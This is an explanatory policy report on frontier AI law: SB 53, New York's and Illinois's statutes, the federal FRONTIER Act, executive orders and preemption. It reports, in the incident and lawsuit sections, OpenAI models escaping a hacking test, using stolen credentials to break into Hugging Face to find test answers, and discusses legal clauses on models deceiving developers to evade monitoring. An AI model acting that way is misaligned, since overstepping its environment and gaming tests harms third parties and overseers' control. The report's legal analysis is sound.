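The central duty, to publish a safety framework and follow it, falls only on large developers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the framework to describe how the company approaches ten topics, including the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the company applies at those thresholds, the protection of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight.

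A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

A developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. A small developer's report needs little more than basic product information, such as the release date, languages and intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which it involved outside evaluators. Labs already publish most of this in system cards, the technical reports that accompany their models, and can use these to comply with the law.

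Large developers also send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months. A California developer can set another reasonable schedule, while New York and Illinois must agree to any change. The summaries give the state some information about models that nobody outside the company can use. But the state sees only a summary of whatever assessment the developer chose to make, and SB 53 gives officials no power to test the models.

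The law sets no minimum standard for any of the ten topics. For example, a framework must describe the company's approach to using outside evaluators, but the law does not require the company to use any.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, argues in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that xAI complies with SB 53 through a "barebones" framework that describes its practices in cursory and general terms. He sees no realistic way under the Act to make xAI match the detail its competitors usually provide. He still thinks the law's light touch is generally a good thing.

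SB 53 penalises a large developer for failing to publish a "compliant document", and California's attorney general could argue that a document this thin does not qualify. That argument would be strong if the framework skipped one of the ten topics, but much weaker if it gave each topic a vague paragraph, because the Act requires only a description of the company's approach.

New York's wording is slightly stronger because it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic. The state's new office can also write rules to implement the Act and add reporting or publication requirements. Bullock agrees that such rules could help in theory but doubts, for practical and constitutional reasons, that a state financial regulator could closely supervise Californian software companies.

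All three laws give a company 30 days to publish a material change to its framework and the justification for it. Read literally, this means a company could loosen a safeguard, release a model under the looser rule and tell the public almost a month later. The ban on false statements about compliance would limit what it could say in the meantime.

### What counts as an incident

The reporting deadlines matter less than they seem to, because few events trigger them. A critical safety incident must fit one of four descriptions:

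- someone gains access to, alters or steals model weights, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a leading model, the developer would therefore not have to report the theft until someone was hurt. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice would have to report it within five days. Only the deception clause can require a report before anyone is hurt, and the company itself judges whether the risk has materially increased.

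An incident in July 2026 exposed this gap. During a test of hacking skill, OpenAI's models escaped onto the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to leave the test environment. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that they used stolen credentials among other methods, after reasoning that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. A break-in that injures no one and costs far less than $1 billion does not fit the first three descriptions. It might fit the fourth if the models deceived OpenAI in order to escape, but a lawyer could argue that exploiting a technical weakness is not deception. New York and Illinois copied California's definition, so their shorter deadline would have made no difference.

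### Whistleblowers

California and Illinois forbid frontier developers from punishing or silencing "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if those activities are legal. Bullock considers this kind of protection crucial because legal AI development could create serious risks that the government ought to know about.

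California also makes retaliation cases easier to win. Once an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A court can award the employee's legal fees and order temporary relief while the case continues. Large developers in both states must run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to the person who raised a concern, and report the concerns to officers and directors every quarter.

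California's definition of a covered employee is narrow. An engineer there who trains models but has no safety role must rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. Illinois amended its general whistleblower statute to protect any employee who reports a violation of SB 315. New York's general labour law protects employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, which partly makes up for the lack of whistleblower protections in the RAISE Act.

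### The Illinois audit

Illinois will require large developers to have a yearly audit by an outside firm, starting in 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. California and New York do not require this. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have technical expertise in frontier model safety, or to hire people who do. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the findings.

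The lab must show the auditor all materials reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, but it may require auditors to read them on its premises without taking notes. The auditor then reports whether the lab has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The emergency agency and the attorney general also receive the redacted version, and the Act does not clearly entitle them to more.

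The auditor checks whether the lab followed its framework but does not have to judge whether the framework would prevent a catastrophe, so a lab with a barebones framework could pass easily. The audit could matter a good deal for a lab with a detailed framework, because outsiders currently have to infer compliance from what the company publishes.

Bullock objects that labs choose and pay their own auditors, so he expects audit firms to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. The ban on payment by results does not solve this, since a lab that dislikes one year's report can hire another auditor the next year. Illinois does not license auditors, and SB 315 gives no agency express power to set detailed standards for them. According to Bullock, only the uncertain threat of a later lawsuit would deter a lab from hiring an auditor that would approve its work without scrutiny. He calls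 the provisions well designed and blames the state's limited capacity for the problem.

American public companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but a national board registers those auditors, inspects their work and can bar them from practice. The board exists because auditors failed to prevent accounting scandals in the early 2000s, such as Enron's. Illinois has adopted private auditing without that supervision, in a field with few experienced auditors and no settled standards.

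### Penalties and the officials behind them

In each state, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. In Illinois, it is also liable if it fails to commission an audit.

Total penalties could exceed the headline figures, because none of the laws defines a single violation. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that they do not clearly cap the penalty for a continuing breach, so a state might count several violations in one day. No court has yet decided whether each day of non-compliance is a separate violation.

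SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for financial penalties. It does not empower an official to delay a release, order a new safeguard or withdraw a model. The Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews incident reports but has no power under the Act to investigate a lab. The state's technology department must recommend updates to the Act's definitions each year from 2027, but the legislature would have to enact them.

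New York has come closer to creating a regulator. Its Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers and has enforced cybersecurity rules against them for almost a decade, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. Large developers will have to file a statement of their ownership and contacts before operating a frontier model in the state, and will share the cost of the department's new office. Illinois has a similar system of filings and fees. In both states the agency itself can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file, a trivial sum for a leading lab. The fees are more useful because they pay for staff without a yearly fight over the state budget.

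### What the vetoed bill would have added

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have set a standard for the safety of the model itself. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid critical harms. It would also have prohibited them from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause a critical harm. A developer could have followed its written plan and still broken the law if the plan was inadequate. SB 53 mentions due care only in its opening statement of legislative intent, which creates no duty.

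The bill would have required yearly outside audits as well as the shutdown capability, which had to exist before training began. It would also have covered more companies because, as CSIS notes, it placed obligations on auditors and suppliers of computing power as well as on developers. Data-centre operators would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

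For violations that caused harm or threatened public safety, the maximum penalty would have been 10 per cent of the value of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 per cent for later violations. A developer that spent $500 million on that computing power would have faced a penalty of up to $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one, compared with $1 million under SB 53. The attorney general could also have asked a court for an injunction.

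Newsom objected that SB 1047 regulated models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and might overlook smaller models that were just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Between the two bills, he commissioned an expert report that recommended greater transparency, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as a "very light-touch" attempt to implement the report. The important change was therefore from requiring companies to make their models reasonably safe to requiring them to disclose how they try to do so.

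### SB 53's first year

The first public complaint came in February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the group's argument that OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that level against the model deceiving its users or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

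OpenAI denied any breach. It said the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that its tests had not found this ability. But it conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It had used the safety report that accompanied the model to clarify the framework's wording. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified it before the release, and that an earlier, weaker model already led benchmarks for autonomous work.

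As the dispute shows, a court hearing a case under SB 53 would probably have to interpret a technical document that the defendant wrote and can rewrite, then decide whether the defendant's own tests support its reading. SB 53 excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for breaking a framework, so an honest misreading could still cost the company money. It is unknown whether a court would resolve an ambiguity against the company that created it.

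The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. By early December 2026, no court was known to have imposed a penalty under SB 53.

The office has become more active on AI in general. In February the attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was building an AI accountability programme (Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). He was already investigating xAI over sexual images its chatbot made of people without their consent. In August he opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, and at the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026) reported that he was also "looking very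 closely" at Anthropic.

In mid-November California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) ties the claim to the Hugging Face incident. A year after SB 53 became law, the state's most important case against a frontier lab concerns an event that the Act's reporting duty probably does not cover.

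### General state law

Bonta's suit calls OpenAI a public nuisance (AP, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or comfort of a community. This centuries-old doctrine has no compute threshold and does not require 50 deaths. If the state wins, a court can order OpenAI to remove the danger, a remedy SB 53 does not provide.

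But general law is slow and hard to predict. California cities and counties sued paint makers over lead in 2000 and settled for $305 million in 2019. A lab also cannot learn from nuisance law what it must do before a test or release, because a judge decides afterward what was unreasonable.

States without a frontier AI statute can also use general law. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, alleging that the company launched ChatGPT through deceptive practices and disregarded safety warnings (Faegre Drinker, 2026). The complaint from the Florida Attorney General's Office relies on the state's ban on deceptive and unfair trade practices. After the Hugging Face break-in, 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026), and the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) followed with a subpoena. The attorneys general of Florida,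 Iowa and Alabama are all Republicans, while California, New York and Illinois passed their frontier laws under Democratic governors, so states that might never enact a law like SB 53 are acting under general law.

Private groups have sought the strictest limits. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026).

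California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and lets courts issue injunctions against them. Private plaintiffs must show they lost money or property, which is difficult when the main harm lies in the future. The state's Supreme Court eased that rule in 2023 by holding that an organisation can qualify if it spent its own resources responding to the practice. Plaintiffs can also use the law to enforce other statutes. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private suits for breaches of their frontier laws, but California's SB 53 reserves only its civil penalty for the attorney general. A nonprofit could therefore argue that a lab that breaks its own framework is engaging in an unlawful business practice, and ask for an injunction instead of a fine.

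The plaintiffs in the Public Citizen suit are asking for much more than that. To grant it, a judge would have to find that developing frontier models is itself unfair, although the legislature chose to regulate that activity rather than ban it. An order stopping all five labs is therefore very unlikely. But if the companies' first attempts to have the case dismissed fail, the plaintiffs could demand internal safety documents and question executives under oath, which SB 53 gives them no right to do.

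## What could US federal law add?

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois do not let any official order a lab to stop training or using a model. A federal statute could grant that power, but as of early December 2026 Congress had not passed one, though members had published several proposals since June. The executive branch has acted twice on its own authority. It first invited labs to submit models for testing, then restricted exports of one company's models.

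### What Washington can do that a state cannot

Congress can regulate any company that does business across state or national borders, so a federal duty would still apply to a lab that moved its training from California to Texas. It would also avoid the objection that one state is governing conduct in another.

The federal government holds secret information that some tests require. Testers must know the right answers to judge whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon, and many of those answers are classified. State officials and private auditors rarely have the necessary clearances, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, can work with the nuclear weapons laboratories and the intelligence agencies.

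Federal law could extend the reach of rulemaking and stop orders, powers that already exist at state or EU level. New York's financial regulator can write rules for frontier developers, but a federal agency's rules would apply nationwide. The European Commission can withdraw a model from the EU market, but it would struggle to halt training or internal use in California, which a US order could do.

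### From a broad draft to a narrower bill

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft. In *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, the law firm Akin Gump calls it the most comprehensive bipartisan AI framework proposed by that time. The draft would suspend some state laws for three years, and it also covers job losses, cybersecurity, fraud and research funding. For frontier developers, it proposes transparency rules, audits by licensed private bodies, and whistleblower protections.

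The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would also have established CAISI by statute, with duties that included evaluating American and foreign systems. The draft defined a critical safety incident to include any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", which, read literally, would cover a user talking a chatbot past its safeguards. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) nevertheless reported that a safety group complained the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

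On 23 July the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), they developed it as part of the June framework. Three Republicans and three Democrats backed the bill, including its four co-sponsors.

Safety groups liked it better. In a Trahan press release republished by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes outside auditing of AI, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date but still wanted improvements. Charlie Bullock, also quoted in the release, praised the revision but warned that flaws remained.

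One of the losses was whistleblower protection. Any member of the public, including an employee, could confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department, but the bill would not stop a company from firing the employee for it. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), slightly overstates the problem by objecting that the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue for reporting violations.

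### The FRONTIER Act's duties

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier also has the duties of those below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
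| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly outside audit; report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over the past 36 months | Retain a licensed body to assess continuously whether its safeguards are adequate |

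All five leading labs would probably be in the top tier, because the bill counts the revenue and spending of affiliated companies. A start-up with no revenue would stay in the bottom tier however much it spent, but unlike the state laws, the bill would let the government fine it for failing to report an incident.

The safety framework must cover nine topics, most of which also appear in California's SB 53. The important addition is that the Commerce Department would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. This would address the problem Bullock identified at xAI, whose "barebones" framework seems to satisfy California's law.

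The drafting leaves some doubt about how the government would enforce those minimum rules. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, frameworks must conform to them. But the section that requires a framework does not say so, and the penalties are for breaching that section. A lab could therefore argue that a thin framework breaks the minimum rules but incurs no penalty, though adding one sentence would fix this.

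The bill would also broaden incident reporting. A company would have to report unauthorised access to model weights or loss of control over a model even if nobody was hurt, whereas the state laws require a report of these events only if death or injury results.

Penalties would reach $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing breach counted separately. A lab that went a year without publishing a framework could owe $365 million. The US attorney general and any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the federal reports could sue for the money and for an injunction ordering the lab to comply.

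### Licensed verifiers

The yearly audit resembles the one in Illinois, in which an outside firm checks whether a lab followed its own framework. For the largest labs, an independent verification organization (IVO) would also judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. An IVO is a private body that the government licenses for this work.

An applicant for a licence would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for measuring risk and prescribing fixes. The lab would have to give its IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems, including for models used only inside the company. At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the Commerce Department and the lab at the same time, so the lab could not soften it first. The lab would then have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO another seven to judge whether it was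 adequate.

A lab would still choose its own IVO and presumably pay it, an arrangement Bullock objected to in the Illinois audits. But an IVO would have more to lose than an Illinois auditor. The department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified fell short of the required standard, unless the IVO had spotted the problem and the lab had failed to make the recommended fix. The threat of losing the licence matters more because the bill protects IVOs from almost every lawsuit over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct.

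The bill does not clearly require a lab to do what its IVO recommends. The attorney general could seek a penalty if a lab refused access, failed to respond or misrepresented its response, but the list of punishable violations does not include having inadequate safeguards. The department could fill this gap by rule, since the bill requires it to specify when corrective action is mandatory. Without such a rule, the lab would face embarrassment from having to publish a redacted version of the report, and a possible emergency order if the danger became imminent.

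### How much risk the bill would accept

An IVO would assess whether a lab had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning safeguards good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The June draft contained the same test.

If a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to an attack that killed a million people, the expected toll would be 100 deaths. US transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so the expected loss would be about $1.3 billion. A model that brought its users $20 billion in benefits would easily pass, even if another safeguard costing $10 million could have halved the risk.

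The test compares total benefits with total risk, so a lab could pass without adopting every safeguard that is worth its cost. The test also allows more risk as models become more useful. The people who bear the risk may not be those who receive the benefits, and the bill does not specify how an IVO should weigh one group against the other. An IVO could use a stricter method if the department approved it.

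Supporters of the test can reply that a flat ban on any serious risk would stop all frontier development, and that SB 53 sets no standard of acceptable risk. A comparison of benefits and risks would at least require someone outside the company to write down an estimate. The harder problem is that nobody knows how to estimate the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe to within a factor of ten, so two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

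### Orders to stop a model

Under the bill, the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could first issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, on a preliminary judgement. The lab would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but if the danger left no time, the secretary could act first and explain in writing. The lab would have ten days to request a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. The secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request.

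A final order requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and lasts 90 days. The secretary could renew it any number of times, but each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts. If the lab requested a hearing on the tenth day and the decision took the full 30 days, the secretary would have only five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. A second provisional order would need materially different facts.

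An order would also cover modified copies of the model, so a lab could not avoid the order by fine-tuning the model and renaming it. Unless the order exempted them, later models trained substantially on that model's outputs would be covered too. But an order could not retrieve open weights that thousands of people had already downloaded.

Each violation would carry a fine of up to $10 million, again counted daily. Epoch AI's estimate implies that Anthropic spends over $100 million a day on computing, so a leading lab could afford the fine for a while. The criminal penalty is probably the better deterrent, since anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

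The secretary could abuse this power as well as neglect it. No court could review a provisional order until a final order followed, except on constitutional claims. A secretary with a grudge against a company could therefore block a release for 45 days, then let the order lapse without a judge examining the evidence. The written reasons, the hearing and a duty to notify Congress within three days offer some protection, but 45 days is a long delay when developers replace their models every few months.

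The word "imminent" also excludes many risks. A lab with poor security and careless testing might run a high risk over several years without posing a present or impending danger on any particular day. The government would have to rely on audits, IVO reports and ordinary penalties to address that kind of problem.

### Who would run it

Bullock argues that Congress should build federal capacity early. An agency cannot recruit evaluators, clear them to see secrets and write rules in the week that a dangerous model appears. Even under a cooperative administration, the FRONTIER Act would take effect slowly. If it became law on 1 March 2027, the main rules would be due in late August 2027, and the first frameworks and audits in March 2028. The largest labs would not have to retain an IVO until a year after the first one was licensed, so IVO assessments might not start until late 2028 or 2029.

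The bill does little to build this capacity. It appropriates no money, and the fees it charges large developers may cover only the cost of their registration. It would put a new under secretary of commerce for AI security in charge. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the commerce secretary would appoint this official without Senate confirmation, unlike the department's other under secretaries. The bill never mentions CAISI, which already employs the government's model testers.

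The bill also does not require labs to submit models to CAISI or any other government tester. The under secretary could order an extra IVO assessment and read the unredacted results, but the bill does not expressly allow the department to test a model itself. Classified testing, one of the best reasons for federal involvement, would therefore remain voluntary.

The present commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has pressed the EU to loosen its digital rules, so he might not appoint an energetic regulator at home. An unwilling department could greatly weaken the law without openly defying it. It could write undemanding minimum requirements for frameworks, or raise the thresholds for coverage, which the bill does not let it lower. It could also delay licensing any IVO, which would postpone the bill's most demanding requirement indefinitely, because the duty to retain an IVO begins only after the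 first is licensed.

The duties to publish a framework and have it audited would still apply despite such neglect, because they begin a year after enactment whether or not the department has finished its rules. State attorneys general could sue if the federal attorney general did not, although the department would write the procedure for them to opt in. Courts can also order an agency to issue an overdue rule, but they cannot ensure that the rule is good.

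Bullock's argument for starting early is still persuasive for basic capacities such as expert staff, secure reporting channels and a legal right to information. A later administration could use these immediately instead of spending its first two years creating them. The argument is weaker for a bill that displaces state duties as soon as it is enacted and leaves their federal replacements to a reluctant department.

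### Executive action without a new statute

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, two days before the release of the House draft. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes the order as a voluntary framework under which frontier developers work with federal agencies on national security assessments. According to Akin Gump, the order gives the government access to certain frontier models 30 days before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts, and expressly rejects mandatory licensing or clearance.

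Testing under the order could still be useful. A lab may learn from government experts that its model helps with a weapon in a way its own staff could not recognise, and few companies would want to release a model after that warning. But a lab could decline to take part without breaking the law, and it could release its model despite bad results.

An executive order can be stronger if it is based on an existing statute. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government obtain information from industry, to require reports from companies training models above 10^26 operations. A president could therefore impose some reporting duties without Congress, but Biden's requirement ended when Trump revoked the order.

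The administration's second action was much more forceful. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use, the Commerce Department sent the company a directive requiring export licences for its Mythos and Fable models. Mills reports that the department acted after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards, and that the United States had never before applied export controls directly to model weights. A Biden-era rule would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

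The directive took the form of an "is-informed" letter. Under regulations based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the department can inform a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect without public consultation. In 2022 the department used one to restrict Nvidia's sales of advanced chips to China. Export rules can also treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which helps explain how the directive could affect people in California as well as customers in Europe.

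Anthropic could have challenged the directive by arguing that using a model over the internet does not export its weights. The department has generally not treated remote use of software as an export if the customer never receives the software. But the 2018 Act excludes the usual procedure for suing an agency over an unreasonable decision. A company would have to show that the department had exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, and it would risk heavy penalties if it ignored the directive in the meantime.

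The directive was a poor safety measure because an American criminal could exploit weak safeguards as easily as a foreign one. It also set no general standard for Anthropic or its competitors to follow. But it showed that the government could restrict a frontier model within days.

The restrictions seem to have eased since then. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 in July, so at least one foreign government body had access to it. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* described the new Fable model as generally available. It is unclear whether the department withdrew the directive, granted licences or accepted stronger safeguards.

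The FRONTIER Act would limit this kind of action by making its emergency orders the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A lab could ask a court to block any restriction that bypassed this procedure. But the department could still give another reason for an export control, such as keeping a military technology from China, and the lab would then have to prove that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real motive.

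### Where the proposals stand

None of the federal proposals is law, and some are not yet bills.

| Proposal | Form and date | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, 4 June | Transparency, licensed audits, whistleblower protection | Its frontier provisions led to the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Bill, introduced 23 July | Three tiers of duties and emergency orders | No known committee or floor vote |
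| Homeland Security shutdown bill | Bill, introduced in July | Let the department shut down AI systems capable of catastrophic harm | Not enacted |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks | Negotiations, September | Unsettled | No agreed text known |
| Senate Commerce Democrats' plan | Framework, October | Address catastrophic AI risks | Not enacted |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Summary, 19 November | Update the July bill | Full text promised |
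| SAFE AI Act | Outline, 19 November | Depends on bill text still to come | Not enacted |

The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models prompted much of this activity. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the shutdown bill's bipartisan authors cited the incident. In August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, sought to add rules to the act on containing models during tests. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that he wanted a committee to consider the bill in September.

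Progress was slower than he hoped. As of 9 September, LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed no action on the bill since its referral to committees on 23 July. A week later, Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills approved in committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

A bill would need votes from both parties in the Senate, where John Thune, the Republican majority leader, held talks in September with Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. In October Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own framework for catastrophic risks. The same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, a House Democrat proposed a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

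In a 19 November release carried by Targeted News Service, Trahan announced a section-by-section summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later. The exact wording will matter because several weaknesses in the July bill depend on a few words. The most useful changes would be an express duty to follow the minimum framework rules, a fixed date for IVO assessments that does not depend on the department, and whistleblower protection.

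### What Democratic control changes

Democrats will control Congress from January 2027. All pending bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so unless the FRONTIER Act passes in the next few weeks, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and restart the committee process. They could then introduce the revised version.

The new majority will decide which bills get hearings and votes. Cantwell would be in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, which would give her framework a much better chance of becoming a bill. Committee chairs do not need the president's agreement to subpoena company documents or question Commerce Department officials about the June directive. Democrats could also seek more money for CAISI through the annual spending bills, although the president must sign those too.

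Enacting new duties will be much harder. Republicans can still block most bills in the Senate, and the president can veto whatever passes. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported in June that the White House was sceptical of imposing any strict requirements on companies. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so many Republicans would have to support it.

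Two routes are more realistic. Democrats could accept some displacement of state law, which the White House wants, in return for federal duties that the president would sign into law. Or they could attach a modest measure, such as incident reporting or a statutory basis for CAISI, to the annual defence bill. Presidents are reluctant to veto that bill, and when Trump did so in December 2020, Congress had overridden him by 1 January 2021.

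## Can state AI laws survive federal preemption and court challenges?

A state frontier AI law can be invalidated in four ways. The greatest threat by far is that Congress passes a statute that displaces it. A court can also find that it conflicts with existing federal law, burdens interstate trade too heavily, or forces companies to speak in violation of the First Amendment. As of early December 2026, none of these was known to have happened to California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315.

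### Displacement by federal law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law prevails over state law, a principle called preemption. Congress can expressly bar certain state laws. Even if it doesn't, a court can set a state law aside if a company cannot obey both the state and federal rules, if the state law obstructs Congress's goals, or if federal regulation is so complete that it leaves states no room to regulate.

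Two Supreme Court cases about California pork show how much an express preemption clause matters. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), California had banned the sale of meat from pigs too weak to walk. A federal meat inspection statute barred states from adding to its rules for slaughterhouses, and the Court unanimously held that the sales ban did so. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. The challengers relied on the Constitution rather than a federal statute, and lost.

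SB 53 is currently in the same position as the second law. No federal statute sets safety duties for frontier models, so SB 53 has little to conflict with. The testing programme in the June 2026 executive order is voluntary, and a lab can take part and still publish a safety framework. A conflict is most likely over secrecy, for example if federal testers classified a result that a lab had to include in a state report. SB 53 largely avoids this by letting companies redact information to protect national security or comply with federal law.

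### Burdens on interstate trade

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts have inferred that states may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it excessively, even where Congress has passed no law. This limit is called the dormant Commerce Clause.

*Ross* is the leading recent case on state laws with effects in other states. California imports nearly all its pork, so the cost of changing the pens fell mostly on farmers elsewhere. All nine justices rejected the argument that a state law is almost automatically invalid if in practice it controls conduct outside the state. They disagreed about an older balancing test, under which a court strikes down a law whose burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. The pork producers lost five to four, and the dissenters would have let them try to prove the law's burden on interstate trade.

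SB 53 should be easier to defend than the pork law. Four of the five leading labs' parent companies are based in California, so the state is mainly regulating its own industry. The law also treats local and outside companies alike. Writing reports costs a lab very little compared with rebuilding a farm, and a court would weigh that cost against the mass deaths the law might prevent.

SB 53's weak point is its definition of a frontier developer, which does not mention California. Read literally, the definition covers a company that trains a model in Texas and has no staff or customers in California. *Ross* concerned goods sold in the state and did not approve direct regulation of companies with no ties to it. A judge would probably read SB 53 as covering only companies with some connection to California, which would still include all five leading labs.

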